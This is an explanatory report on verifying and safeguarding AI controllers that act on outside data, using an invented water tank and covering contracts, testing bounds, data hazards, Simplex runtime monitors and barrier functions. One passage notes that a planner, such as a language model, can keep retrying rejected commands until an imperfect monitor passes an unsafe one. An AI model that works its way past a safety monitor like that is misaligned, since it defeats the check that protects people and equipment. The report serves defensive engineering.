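# The Safety of AI Systems That Act on Live Outside Data

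## How an AI system comes to depend on outside data

A cyber-physical system joins computers and physical equipment in a loop, so that data changes what the equipment does. Examples range from a boiler with a thermostat to a national electricity grid. For decades engineers have run such systems on fixed rules and mathematical models. More recently they have begun to hand some of the decisions to machine learning programs, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In both cases the equipment acts on data that arrives while it runs, and much of that data comes from sources that the people responsible for the equipment do not control. For example, a pump may start because a weather service forecast a hot afternoon, even if the forecast is wrong.

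### The control loop

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook for industrial systems, divides a control loop into measuring, deciding and acting. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the command. This changes the process, and the sensor measures again. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some plants and every few minutes in others. In nested loops, a slow outer loop may compute the set point for a fast inner one. The inner loop can then work correctly and still pass the outer loop's errors on to the equipment.

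Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, write y for the state of the equipment, i for the input from the environment and u for the controller's decision. With π for the decision rule, the loop computes

u = π(y, i)

over and over. One of their examples is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The conventional version predicts the motion of both cars a short way ahead and picks the best command. The learned version arrives at π by trial and error in a simulator. Across eight such systems, from a wind turbine to a chemical reactor, the models with learned controllers had on average 25.7 percent more functional blocks and 20.5 percent more connections between blocks than the conventional ones, so there are more paths along which a bad input can travel.

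An external input is any data that a system uses while running and whose content its operator does not determine. This includes sensor readings as well as forecasts and prices, even though y looks like the system's own data and only i looks foreign. A water company may own its level sensor, for example, but the reading depends on the water, the sensor's wiring and mounting, and anyone who can tamper with them.

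### Where outside data comes in

Outside data first entered these systems through sensors, and later through online feeds, which are external inputs that a service supplies repeatedly. BrainBox AI, for instance, sells software that sends live commands to a building's heating and cooling equipment, based partly on weather forecasts and data from the electricity utility. Data can also come from other machines. A power station's control system has to exchange data with the grid's control system to match the station's output to demand, though this doesn't require AI.

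Text and images are the newest kinds of outside data that AI systems take in. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads pressure gauges, level indicators and sight glasses from photographs. Boston Dynamics has built the model into its inspection software, and its walking robot Spot takes the pictures on its rounds of a plant. The model zooms in, runs code to estimate where the needle stands between the marks, and reads the printed unit. In Google DeepMind's own test, it succeeded 93 percent of the time, up from 23 percent for the previous version, but still failed 7 percent of the time. The model can also call Google Search during a task, so a robot sent to read a dial may also take in text from the open web.

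Outside data also reaches AI systems through remote commands and software updates, and both played a part when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes ask remote staff to confirm its choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed answers enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and then began a fleet-wide software update to give the cars information about regional power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo's account does not mention. A lost connection, like a backlog of requests, can leave a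 car waiting at a junction for an answer.

| Kind of input | Real system | What comes in, and what it affects | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical sensors | Adaptive cruise control | Distance and relative speed of the car ahead; the car's own speed | Yusuf and Gaaloul |
| Online feeds | Building heating and cooling | Weather forecasts, utility data, grid emission factors; equipment commands | BrainBox AI |
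| Messages from other machines | Power station control | Data from the grid's control system; the station's output | NIST |
| Text and images | Spot inspection robot | Photographs of gauges; the readings in an inspection | Graesser and Xu |
| Remote commands | Waymo taxi | Answers to confirmation requests; whether the car proceeds | Waymo |
| Software updates | Waymo fleet | New software with power-cut information; behaviour at dark signals | Waymo |

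Waymo writes its own commands and updates, so they are external only in that the car has to receive them over a link that can fail. But when a factory buys its controller from a vendor, the vendor decides what an update contains.

The dependence grows when decisions are made off site. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, review designs in which remote data centres do the estimation, planning or learning for a physical plant. The time a decision takes then includes the upload, the queue at the data centre, the computation and the download. The plant's owner has to trust the cloud provider and whoever maintains the stored models, and a misconfigured service or a stolen password can cause equipment at the plant to move. Ali and colleagues recommend keeping fast, safety-critical loops on or near the site and using the cloud for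 long-range planning and for learning across many machines.

### An invented water tank

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a town, a tank and a controller, with round numbers so that readers can check the sums by hand.

A learned controller sets a pump once an hour. The pump delivers between 0 and 150 cubic metres an hour into the tank, and the town uses between 20 and 120. The tank must hold between 200 and 900 cubic metres. The hazards are an overflow and an empty tank. If V is the volume at the start of an hour, P the amount pumped during it and D the amount the town uses, then

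next V = V + P − D.

In one hour the volume can rise by at most 130 cubic metres (full pumping, lowest use) and fall by at most 120 (no pumping, highest use). If the tank starts at 550, the middle of the permitted range, one bad decision is harmless, but three in a row can take it out of range. For example, full pumping with the lowest use would take it past 900 during the third hour.

The controller has four inputs. A level sensor gives a reading R of the volume. A weather service supplies a forecast, useful because people use more water in hot, dry weather. An electricity price feed lets the controller pump when power is cheap. And there are operators' messages, short notes such as a warning that a main will be closed until noon, which a language model turns into something the controller can use. Staff write most of these, but they also forward text from contractors and customers, and the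 forwarded text is what makes the messages an external input. The controller's rule is then

P = π(R, forecast, price, messages).

V does not appear in it. The water follows the first equation, the controller follows the second, and only the sensor connects R to V.

Commercial systems already combine inputs in this way. Tesla's Autobidder uses forecasts of prices, demand and generation to decide when large batteries should trade on the electricity market, and then dispatches them.

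### Safety, security and the ways data can fail

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. Security is the protection of data and systems against deliberate misuse, alteration or disruption. Either can fail without the other. A thief who copies the tank's pumping records breaches security without hurting anyone. Safety can also fail without an attacker, as it did at a real reservoir.

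The upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk power scheme in Missouri was a hilltop basin that the operator, AmerenUE, filled by pumping. It failed in December 2005, and FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by investigators from the US energy regulator, explains how. The conduit that housed the level instruments had worked loose from the dam, and as it moved, the readings dropped below the true level. Staff discovered this in early October and lowered the shut-off setting by two feet (0.6 metres) as a precaution, but on 14 December the pumps still pushed water over the top of the wall. Two backup sensors were meant to stop the pumps if water touched them, but by then they sat higher than the lowest point of the wall, and a change to the control program meant that both had to get wet before the pumps would stop. The embankment gave way, leaving a gap about 200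 metres wide, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. ASDSO, the US association of state dam-safety officials, reports that five people were injured. No learned controller was involved, but one running those pumps would have received the same low readings.

Integrity is the property that data has not changed without authority. At Taum Sauk nobody had tampered with the readings, so they had integrity, and they were false. The tank can show the difference, along with two other ways for data to fail:

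- Integrity fails when an intruder on the network changes a reading of 850 to 450 on its way to the controller.
- Truth fails when the sensor slips on its bracket and sends 450 while the tank holds 850.
- Availability fails when the weather service goes down and no forecast arrives.
- Timeliness fails when a correct reading of 450 arrives three hours late, by which time the tank may hold 840.

In the first two cases the controller receives the same number. If it responds by pumping at full rate while the town's demand is lowest, the volume passes 900 in about 23 minutes, well before the next hourly decision. A digital signature on the message would expose the intruder's change but not the slipped sensor's error, because the sensor really did send that reading.

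*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), from the German institute for occupational safety, distinguishes timeliness from currentness. Timeliness is the delay between an event and its data becoming available, while currentness is whether the data is the right age for its use. Yesterday morning's forecast, delivered within a second of a request, is timely but out of date. The paper also distinguishes accuracy from credibility, which is whether users believe the data. At Taum Sauk, for example, users believed inaccurate readings for a while.

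Which failure matters most depends on the system. On an office network, keeping data secret is a high priority. For industrial systems, NIST usually ranks integrity and availability above confidentiality, with safety above all three, and warns that safety and security can conflict. For example, locking users out after three wrong passwords is sensible on a payroll system, but on the screen used to stop a pump, it could cause an overflow by keeping the operator out.

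### The layers of an industrial network

Operational technology, or OT, is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical systems such as pumps, grids and production lines. Early OT was isolated and ran on specialised equipment and protocols. Operators later adopted ordinary computers and network standards so that head office could follow production and engineers could log in remotely. This removed much of the isolation.

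Engineers usually describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges it in levels from the machinery up to the business offices. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which uses the model to show where AI fits. The table condenses that document.

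| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, data archives | Maintenance predictions, advice to operators |
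| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of plant and office data together |

Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a classification, typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. This is common practice rather than a requirement, but the agencies say more firmly that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop.

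The model is a limited guide to danger. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, points out that it was never meant as a security model. Protection tends to get weaker at the lower levels, where devices have the most direct access to the process. According to NIST, many level 0 sensors and actuators cannot prove their identity, so someone could replay, modify or fake their data. A computer's level also describes only where it sits, which may be far from where its data originated.

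The tank's sensor and pump are at level 0, and the learned controller, which supervises a single process, belongs at level 2. The forecast and the price come from other companies. The messages come from office staff and pass through a language model. The agencies would expect to find that model at level 4 or 5, yet its output now helps to set the pump. Firewalls between the levels can restrict who sends data to the controller, but they cannot ensure that a forecast is accurate.

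Anyone who wants to connect such a controller must answer three questions. The first is what they can verify about its behaviour, since any proof rests on environment assumptions, which are statements about the outside world that may turn out to be false. The second is what they can bound so that the tank stays between 200 and 900 cubic metres even when the reading is wrong. The third is what they must secure before the first outside message reaches the pump.

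## How outside data changes what must be verified

Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets a stated requirement. It is easiest in a closed system, where engineers know the full set of inputs and can show that the requirement holds for every one. The tank's requirement is that the volume stays between 200 and 900 cubic metres. Suppose a fixed rule runs the pump instead of the learned controller. The rule uses only the level reading R, and pumps 120 cubic metres in the next hour if R is below 550, or 20 if R is 550 or more.

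If R always equals the true volume V, the proof has two cases. Below 550, the pump adds 120 and the town takes between 20 and 120, so the volume rises by at most 100 and ends below 650. At 550 or above, the pump adds 20, so the volume falls by at most 100 and ends no lower than 450. A volume that starts in the permitted range is therefore still in it at the end of that hour and every later hour. The proof covers every volume and every demand in the stated ranges without anyone having to run the pump.

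Engineers can do something similar for a learned controller using reachability analysis. They pass a whole set of inputs through the neural network at once, compute a set that contains every possible output, and combine this with a model of the equipment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites tools that handle networks of the size used for control and perception, and a learned emergency-braking controller that researchers verified this way. Each result holds for the input set and equipment model that the analysts specified.

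Engineers have also made systems closed by checking the data itself. Hessami and Sutherland (2020) write in *Safety Critical Integrity Assurance in Large Datasets* that safety engineers traditionally had to prove configuration data correct before first use, which was feasible because the data sets were small. Engineers cannot do this for a live feed, because the data it will deliver later, such as tomorrow's forecast, does not exist yet.

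### What an external input changes

The learned controller takes in a forecast, a price feed and operators' messages. To verify it for all inputs, the vendor's engineers must first define what "all inputs" means. If they choose prices between 0 and 500 euros per megawatt-hour, their proof doesn't cover a price of −40, and wholesale electricity prices do sometimes fall below zero. They can't define a useful set for the operators' messages, because a message can contain any sentence.

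Even when every value stays inside a known set, how often each one occurs can change. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake in 1 percent of the hours when the forecast is above 35 degrees, and such hours made up 0.1 percent of the test period. In testing, the mistake occurred about once in 100,000 hours. In a three-week heatwave when the forecast stays above 35 degrees, the same software makes it about once in 100 hours, or every four days.

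The meaning of a value can also change. If the weather service switches from reporting the day's highest temperature to reporting its average, a day it would have reported as 31 arrives as 24. Because 24 is a plausible temperature, it passes a range check, and the controller pumps too little for a hot day. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network for safety engineers, lists the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter among the incidents in which data may have played a part. Ground software supplied thruster figures in pound-force seconds to navigation software that expected newton-seconds.

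Finally, someone may choose the input values. A mistake that occurs only with an unusual combination of reading, price and forecast might be too rare to matter when the inputs vary by chance, but an attacker who knows the combination can send it on purpose.

### Contracts and a bound on the probability of harm

An assume-guarantee contract makes a system's dependence on the outside world explicit. It pairs an assumption A about the environment with a guarantee G about the system, and requires that G holds if A holds. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a trace, the step-by-step record of one run of the system and its surroundings. A trace satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true for that trace.

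For the fixed pumping rule, G is that the volume stays between 200 and 900. A can be weaker than R = V, requiring only that the reading is within 250 cubic metres of the true volume, that the town uses between 20 and 120, and that the pump delivers what the rule commands. If the reading is below 550, the true volume is below 800 and an hour adds at most 100, so the volume stays below 900. If the reading is 550 or more, the true volume is at least 300 and an hour removes at most 100, so the volume stays at or above 200.

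A contract guarantees nothing when A is false, so a sensor that reads 400 too low can make the tank overflow without any breach of the contract. At Taum Sauk, staff lowered the shut-off setting by two feet, in effect assuming that the readings would be wrong by no more than that, but the error was larger.

The chance of harm over some period, such as an hour, splits into the cases where A holds and where it doesn't:

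P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not A) × P(not A)

Since P(A) and P(harm given not A) are each at most 1, replacing both with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger. This gives

P(harm) ≤ P(harm given A) + P(not A).

Suppose testing shows that the first term is one in a million per hour, and the level sensor gives a badly wrong reading about once in 10,000 hours. The bound is then 1.01 in 10,000 per hour. Nearly all of it comes from the sensor, so making the controller a hundred times better would barely change it. The true risk may be lower than the bound, because a bad reading does not always lead to an overflow, but showing this would require a separate argument about what the system does when A is false.

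For wear and accidents, P(not A) is a frequency. An operator with records from many similar sensors can count how often brackets slip, and that count predicts next year's rate fairly well if the brackets and the maintenance stay the same. But an adversary who finds a way into the sensor's radio link can make A fail at will, even if the records show no failures in the previous ten years.

The intruder can also choose when to act. Under the fixed rule, if a sensor slips while the tank holds 550 cubic metres, at least three and a half hours pass before an overflow, and somebody may notice. An intruder can wait for a night when the tank holds 890 and demand is at its lowest, which leaves six minutes. P(harm given not A) was modest when faults came at random times, but it is close to 1 when an intruder picks the time. Any probability the operator assigns to an attack is a judgement about other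 people's aims and abilities, which may change in response to the operator's defences. It is more useful to work out which values an attacker with a given level of access could send, and check whether G holds for all of them.

### How much testing can show

When a proof is out of reach, engineers test. Suppose a system has run for n hours without a failure, and that each hour is an independent trial with the same unknown failure probability p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

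(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that time would be less than one in twenty. Establishing a bound of one failure in a million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one tank. A single failure in n hours raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

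In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that critical computer-controlled systems typically must fail less than once in a billion demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about 342,000 years for a controller that makes one decision an hour. They conclude that testing cannot be enough at this level, and that engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

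A vendor could instead run a thousand tanks for 3,000 hours each, or 125 days. But if all of them use the same weather service, one bad forecast reaches all thousand in the same hour, so those hours are not independent. A trial that starts on 1 January also ends in early May, before any summer demand. A simulator is faster still, but its forecasts and prices come from a model. In each case the 3/n bound applies only to conditions like the test's.

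A changed feed therefore undermines the evidence even if the test record is flawless. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. Then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d.

The operator can keep a claim of roughly one in a million only if d is also around one in a million. If the new weather service sends a nonsensical forecast once in 10,000 hours and the old one never did, the bound rises to 1.01 in 10,000, the same figure as for the faulty sensor. The three million hours are still good evidence about hours that resemble the old ones, but the operator now has to show how often the new hours do. The only direct way to measure a difference as small as one in a million is to collect millions of hours from the new feed.

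### When connected systems react to each other

Proofs about separate components are easy to combine when data flows in one direction. If a sensor's maker guarantees readings accurate to within 50 cubic metres and a pumping rule needs them accurate to within 250, the guarantee satisfies one of the assumptions in the proof about the pumping rule. Proofs are harder to combine when two systems respond to each other, because each proof may then depend on how the other system behaves.

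Suppose a neighbouring town has a similar tank and learned controller, and one water main feeds both pumps. The main can carry 240 cubic metres an hour, and pressure drops in both towns if the pumps draw more. Each vendor proves a contract that its pump will draw at most 120 in the next hour if the level reading is accurate and the other pump drew at most 120 in the previous hour. The reasoning is circular but sound, provided that both pumps start at 120 or less and the readings are accurate, because each hour's guarantees supply the next hour's assumptions.

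If one false reading causes the first pump to draw 150 for an hour, the second controller's assumption is false in the next hour, so its contract allows it to draw 150. An hour later the same is true of the first controller, and so on. The total can reach 270 in every hour from then on, long after the reading is correct again, and neither controller ever breaks its contract. To rule this out, somebody has to analyse the two systems together, for example by proving that they return to 120 after a disturbance. The price feed creates a similar loop. If thousands of controllers pump when power is cheap, their combined demand raises the price, which each vendor may have tested as if the controllers did not affect it.

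Bloomfield and Rushby call these system failures, and regard many of the worst recent accidents as either system failures or component faults that grew into them. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved its MCAS flight-control software, the Ariane 5 rocket explosion and the CrowdStrike software outage. They think a common cause is that engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly. They expect AI to make this worse, because abilities such as handling natural language tie a system more closely to the people around it. An engineer's diagram of the tank might show the sensor, the controller and the pump, but would probably leave out the contractor whose email a staff member forwarded.

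### Combining proofs with tests

ScenicProver combines evidence about a system's components into one figure for the whole system. Its user divides the system into components, gives each a contract, and supports each contract with a machine-checked proof, a set of simulated test runs or an explicit assumption. If two components meet their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the tool calculates that both do so with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, which is 98 percent when each component is at 99 percent.

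Vin and colleagues first tried it on a simplified automatic emergency brake, which has to keep a car from getting too close to the one in front. Three sensors estimate the distance. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if the air is free of rain and snow. The third is a camera with a learned model and no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three estimates. Since the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, the system's estimate is accurate whenever the radar and laser both are, however wrong the camera is.

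Both makers' conditions held in 35 percent of the simulated situations. The proof about the median made testing unnecessary in those situations, so all the simulation time could go to the other 65 percent. After eight hours, the tool could show with 99.8 percent confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 percent. Without the sensor guarantees, it could show only 91.55 percent at the same confidence. Testing for 15 minutes with the guarantees gave a better result than testing for eight hours without them.

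The second case was a simulated drone flying along a wall in wind. It finds its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors, and each method has rated conditions, such as good reception or light wind. All the rated conditions held in 53 percent of the situations. After eight hours, the lower bound at 99.9 percent confidence was 99.81 percent, compared with 99.61 percent for testing the drone as a whole. The proofs for the brake had taken a long time to write by hand, but Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Using Claude Code doesn't weaken the result, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and the proof checker Lean verifies each proof.

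These figures are far from one failure in a million. The brake's bound still allows a failure in about one run in 18. More simulation could not have raised that bound above 99 percent, because Vin and colleagues assumed without testing that full braking slows the car as specified with at least 99 percent probability. The method also requires that the test runs be independent and that the pieces of evidence not influence each other. Its results describe the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

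The share of situations that a proof covers also depends on the environment. Suppose a sensor system is proved correct in 35 percent of conditions and succeeds 93 percent of the time in the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.93, or about 95.5 percent. In a rainier place, where the proof covers only 10 percent of conditions, the rate falls to 93.7 percent. Separate contracts reduce how much must be verified again when something changes. If the tank's weather service changes, its owner has to redo the contracts that mention the forecast, but a proof about the pump still holds. If the owner had only tested the system as a whole, all of it would need testing again.

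### Placing little trust in learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby would go further and avoid relying on the learned component where possible. Because testing alone falls short, they want engineers to understand why a component works. Engineers can do this for conventional software because they designed it step by step. A learned component gets its behaviour from a limited set of examples, and its inner workings are too opaque to understand in the same way. Engineers should therefore assume that it will sometimes fail, and surround it with simpler components that catch the failures. Their position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), describes learned parts as untrusted black boxes that need external checks while they run. They note that engineers have long used similar methods for bought-in software of uncertain origin.

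Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with an approach that tries to make the learned part itself trustworthy through training, testing and built-in safeguards. Real designs fall between the two, depending on how much of the safety argument relies on the learned part. They concede that a pure version of their own approach is often impossible. A self-driving car must locate the other cars, and so must a device that checks its steering, which may require a second learned system. In that case, they recommend that the second system work differently from the first and be backed by further, simpler checks.

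The verification results that Zheng and colleagues cite are the best evidence against treating every learned part as a black box. If we set aside the messages, the tank's controller has a few numerical inputs and one output, and it may well be possible to prove properties of a network that small. External data is still a reason to add outside checks. Even a perfect proof about the network would cover only the specified inputs, and a bad reading could cause the fixed rule to flood the ground around the tank even if an engineer understood every line of it. For the same reason, a check that uses the same false reading as the controller gives little protection.

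### Data as a source of hazards

Safety engineers traditionally look for hazards in hardware and software. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) adds data as a separate subject of analysis. It lists 24 properties of data, among them timeliness, completeness, resolution and the order of messages, and treats the loss of a property as the usual way data becomes hazardous. Whether a property is lost depends on what the data is for. The guidance defines integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered", which is broader than the meaning used here.

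In one example, a data link connected several safety-critical systems, and a faulty transmitter filled it with random noise. The receivers' error checks worked as designed, but the designers had assumed that errors would be rare. Under constant noise, several messages a second passed the checks by chance, with potentially lethal results. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a link uses a 16-bit checksum and receives 200,000 random messages a second. The checksum accepts about one random message in 65,536, so about three get through every second.

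The guidance also covers correct data, which can still be hazardous. On a ship's electronic chart, zooming out can make a small rock disappear from the screen when the crew needs to see it. Rejecting bad data can be hazardous too. In a 2020 safety review, the reviewers had planned for the system to detect and discard bad data, but had not considered what would happen if it kept doing so for a long time. If the tank's controller discards every level reading for a day, it has to use something else to decide when to pump.

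The guidance's most important requirement for outside data is that either someone shows that the data has the properties it needs before the system acts on it, or the system has adequate defences against data that lacks them. Anyone who claims to follow the guidance must also analyse how the system interacts with other systems and how malicious data could make it behave. These duties continue through every later change, including an increase in a sensor's accuracy. The guidance gives an engineer a thorough list of things to examine, but it does not give a probability for any of them.

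### Restricting, checking or doing without an input

When nobody can verify an assumption about an outside input in advance, the operator can restrict the input, check the assumption during operation, or make the system safe regardless of the input. The operator can treat different inputs to the same system differently.

Restricting the inputs makes the system closed again. The tank's operator could reduce the price to three bands, round the forecast to whole degrees between 0 and 40, and replace free-text messages with a menu of ten. That makes 3 × 41 × 10 = 1,230 combinations, and the vendor can verify the controller for each one over the full range of level readings. However, the controller loses some useful detail, and a permitted value can still be false, as when someone selects "main closed until noon" when the main is open.

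A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks data or commands during operation, can watch for signs that an assumption has failed. The tank's volume can fall by at most 120 cubic metres in an hour, so a reading that drops by 400 in that time must be wrong. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status in such cases instead of passing on a doubtful value as fact. The rest of the system then needs a safe way to carry on without that value. Checking the hourly change misses slow errors. If the reading drifts by an extra 10 cubic metres an hour, each step can look normal, but after 26 hours the error exceeds the 250 cubic metres that the fixed rule can tolerate.

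An input doesn't have to be trusted if safety doesn't depend on it. The fixed rule's contract doesn't mention the forecast, the price or the messages, so it holds even if an attacker writes all three. An operator who wants the learned controller's savings can let that controller choose commands within a safety envelope, which is a set of commands shown to be safe and is calculated from the level alone. A bad forecast could then waste electricity but could not empty the tank. The level reading is harder to do without. When the sensor shows 450, the fixed rule pumps 120 cubic metres whether the tank holds 450 or 850.

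## Limiting actions whatever the input says

Runtime assurance restricts what a controller can do while a system runs, so that safety does not depend on the controller choosing well. At every decision, a learned, unverified controller proposes a command, and a small, verified monitor calculates the worst outcome that command could have, given the current state of the equipment and the known limits on everything else. Depending on the result, the monitor passes the command, corrects it or replaces it with one from a backup controller. Engineers must verify the monitor, the backup and a model of the equipment, but not the learned controller.

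### The tank's safety envelope

The tank's monitor needs the water equation, next V = V + P − D, and the range of demand, 20 to 120 cubic metres an hour. An overflow is most likely when demand is lowest, so V + P − 20 must be at most 900. The tank is most likely to run low when demand is highest, so V + P − 120 must be at least 200. The pump delivers between 0 and 150, so at volume V the monitor permits any pump rate from

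max(0, 320 − V) to min(150, 920 − V).

| Volume V | Lowest permitted rate | Highest permitted rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 120 | 150 |
| 250 | 70 | 150 |
| 550 | 0 | 150 |
| 850 | 0 | 70 |
| 900 | 0 | 20 |

Suppose the tank contains 850 cubic metres and the weather service wrongly forecasts a heatwave. The learned controller's command would add 150 cubic metres, bringing the total to 980 if demand were at its lowest. The monitor ignores the forecast and allows only 70, so the level cannot pass 900.

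The permitted range is never empty, even at 200 or 900, so each hour ends at a volume that leaves a safe command for the next hour. Engineers call a set of states with this property control invariant. Not every system has one. If the tank's pump could deliver only 100, a long spell of demand at 120 would drain the tank by 20 an hour, and even a full tank would fall below 200 after 35 hours, whatever the monitor did.

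### Switching to a backup controller

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which was already 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. *GURU* (2026), which applies the architecture to teams of AI agents, credits it to the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version in which a complex controller and a simple backup controller both compute commands continuously. A monitor checks whether the system is about to breach a safety limit, and decision logic chooses which command reaches the equipment.

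Simplex switches from one controller to the other, while other designs change the proposed command as little as possible. The fixed pumping rule could serve as the tank's backup, since its commands always lie in the permitted range. If the tank is at 850 and the controller proposes 150, a Simplex monitor would switch to the fixed rule, which pumps 20, while the correcting monitor would lower the command to 70.

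Simplex normally requires a proof that the backup is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can also be a neural network. They proved that the design prevents collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

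The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If the learned controller keeps causing the same problem after the backup fixes it, the system stays safe but never finishes its task. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) uses a score for how far a robot is from completing its task. Before the learned controller takes over again, the backup must lower the score by more than the worst single learned action can raise it. For example, if one bad action can add at most 3 points and the backup must remove at least 5, each cycle of recovery and bad action lowers the score by at least 2. A robot that starts a recovery with 20 points can then go through at most ten such cycles.

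The robot reached its goal in all 20 simulated runs with this rule and in 18 without it. Heydari Shahna and colleagues also tried the rule on a 6,000-kilogram robot, with the supervisor checking the rule every 50 milliseconds. In 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground, the backup took over eight times and returned control each time. Their mathematical guarantee assumes exact knowledge of the robot's state and a valid model of its motion. They did not verify either assumption for the real machine, so the trials show that the switching works in practice but do not confirm the guarantee.

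### Predicting the worst outcome

The tank calculation is a small example of reachability analysis, applied to one command at a time while the system runs. The monitor passes a command only if every volume that could result lies between 200 and 900. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies the same test to self-driving cars. The car's monitor computes the region the car could reach, and switches to a safety controller if that region touches an obstacle or anywhere another car could reach.

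A small onboard computer may not have time to compute these sets. Engineers can compute one safe region in advance, but it has to suit every situation, so it is smaller than it needs to be in most of them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) does the heavy analysis in advance and then adapts the region to current conditions. The extra work took 0.03 milliseconds on average, but a safety argument has to be based on the worst case, which was 4.13 of the 50 milliseconds available for each decision.

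### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state a number, h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The monitor then limits how quickly that number can fall. For a system that makes decisions at regular intervals, the condition is

h(sₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(sₖ).

Here sₖ is the state at step k, sₖ₊₁ is the next state if the command goes ahead, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the remaining margin one step may use. If h(sₖ) is zero or more, h(sₖ₊₁) must be too, so a system that starts safe stays safe. A typical barrier filter chooses the command closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies the condition.

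For the tank's upper limit, h(V) = 900 − V. With demand at its lowest, the condition becomes

P ≤ 20 + γ(900 − V).

Setting γ to 1 gives the earlier limit of 920 − V. With γ = 0.2 and the tank at 850, the limit is 30 instead of 70, so the volume approaches 900 gradually. This leaves some room for error in the model, but if γ is too small, the upper and lower conditions can conflict. The lower limit has its own function, V − 200, which requires P ≥ 120 − γ(V − 200). With γ = 0.1 and the tank at 550, P must be at most 55 to meet the upper condition and at least 85 to meet the lower one. No command meets both, even though the tank is in the middle of its range and almost any command would be harmless.

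### Replacing the controller without repeating the proof

Vendors update learned controllers often, and runtime assurance promises that they can do so without redoing the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this promise holds. The controller must have no other route to the equipment, and the monitor must be right about the whole set of commands it would permit. Being right about each command separately is not enough. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of passing any given unsafe command, and a controller can keep proposing new ones, the chance that one gets through is

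1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

after k independent tries. That is 40 percent after ten tries and 92 percent after fifty. The controller needs no hostile intent, since many planners, including language models that propose actions, simply retry after a rejection.

The tank's monitor avoids this problem because it calculates the permitted range before it processes the request, so its guarantee holds for any controller. The chance of a breach over a period is at most the sum of the monitor's risks at each step, plus the risk that the design-time proof about the equipment and the backup does not hold. If the monitor's risk is one in a million per hour, it adds up to about 0.9 percent a year. Wan and colleagues also show that if the monitor's calculation involves no randomness, all of its statistical risk comes from estimating the state of the equipment.

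### Where the guarantee ends

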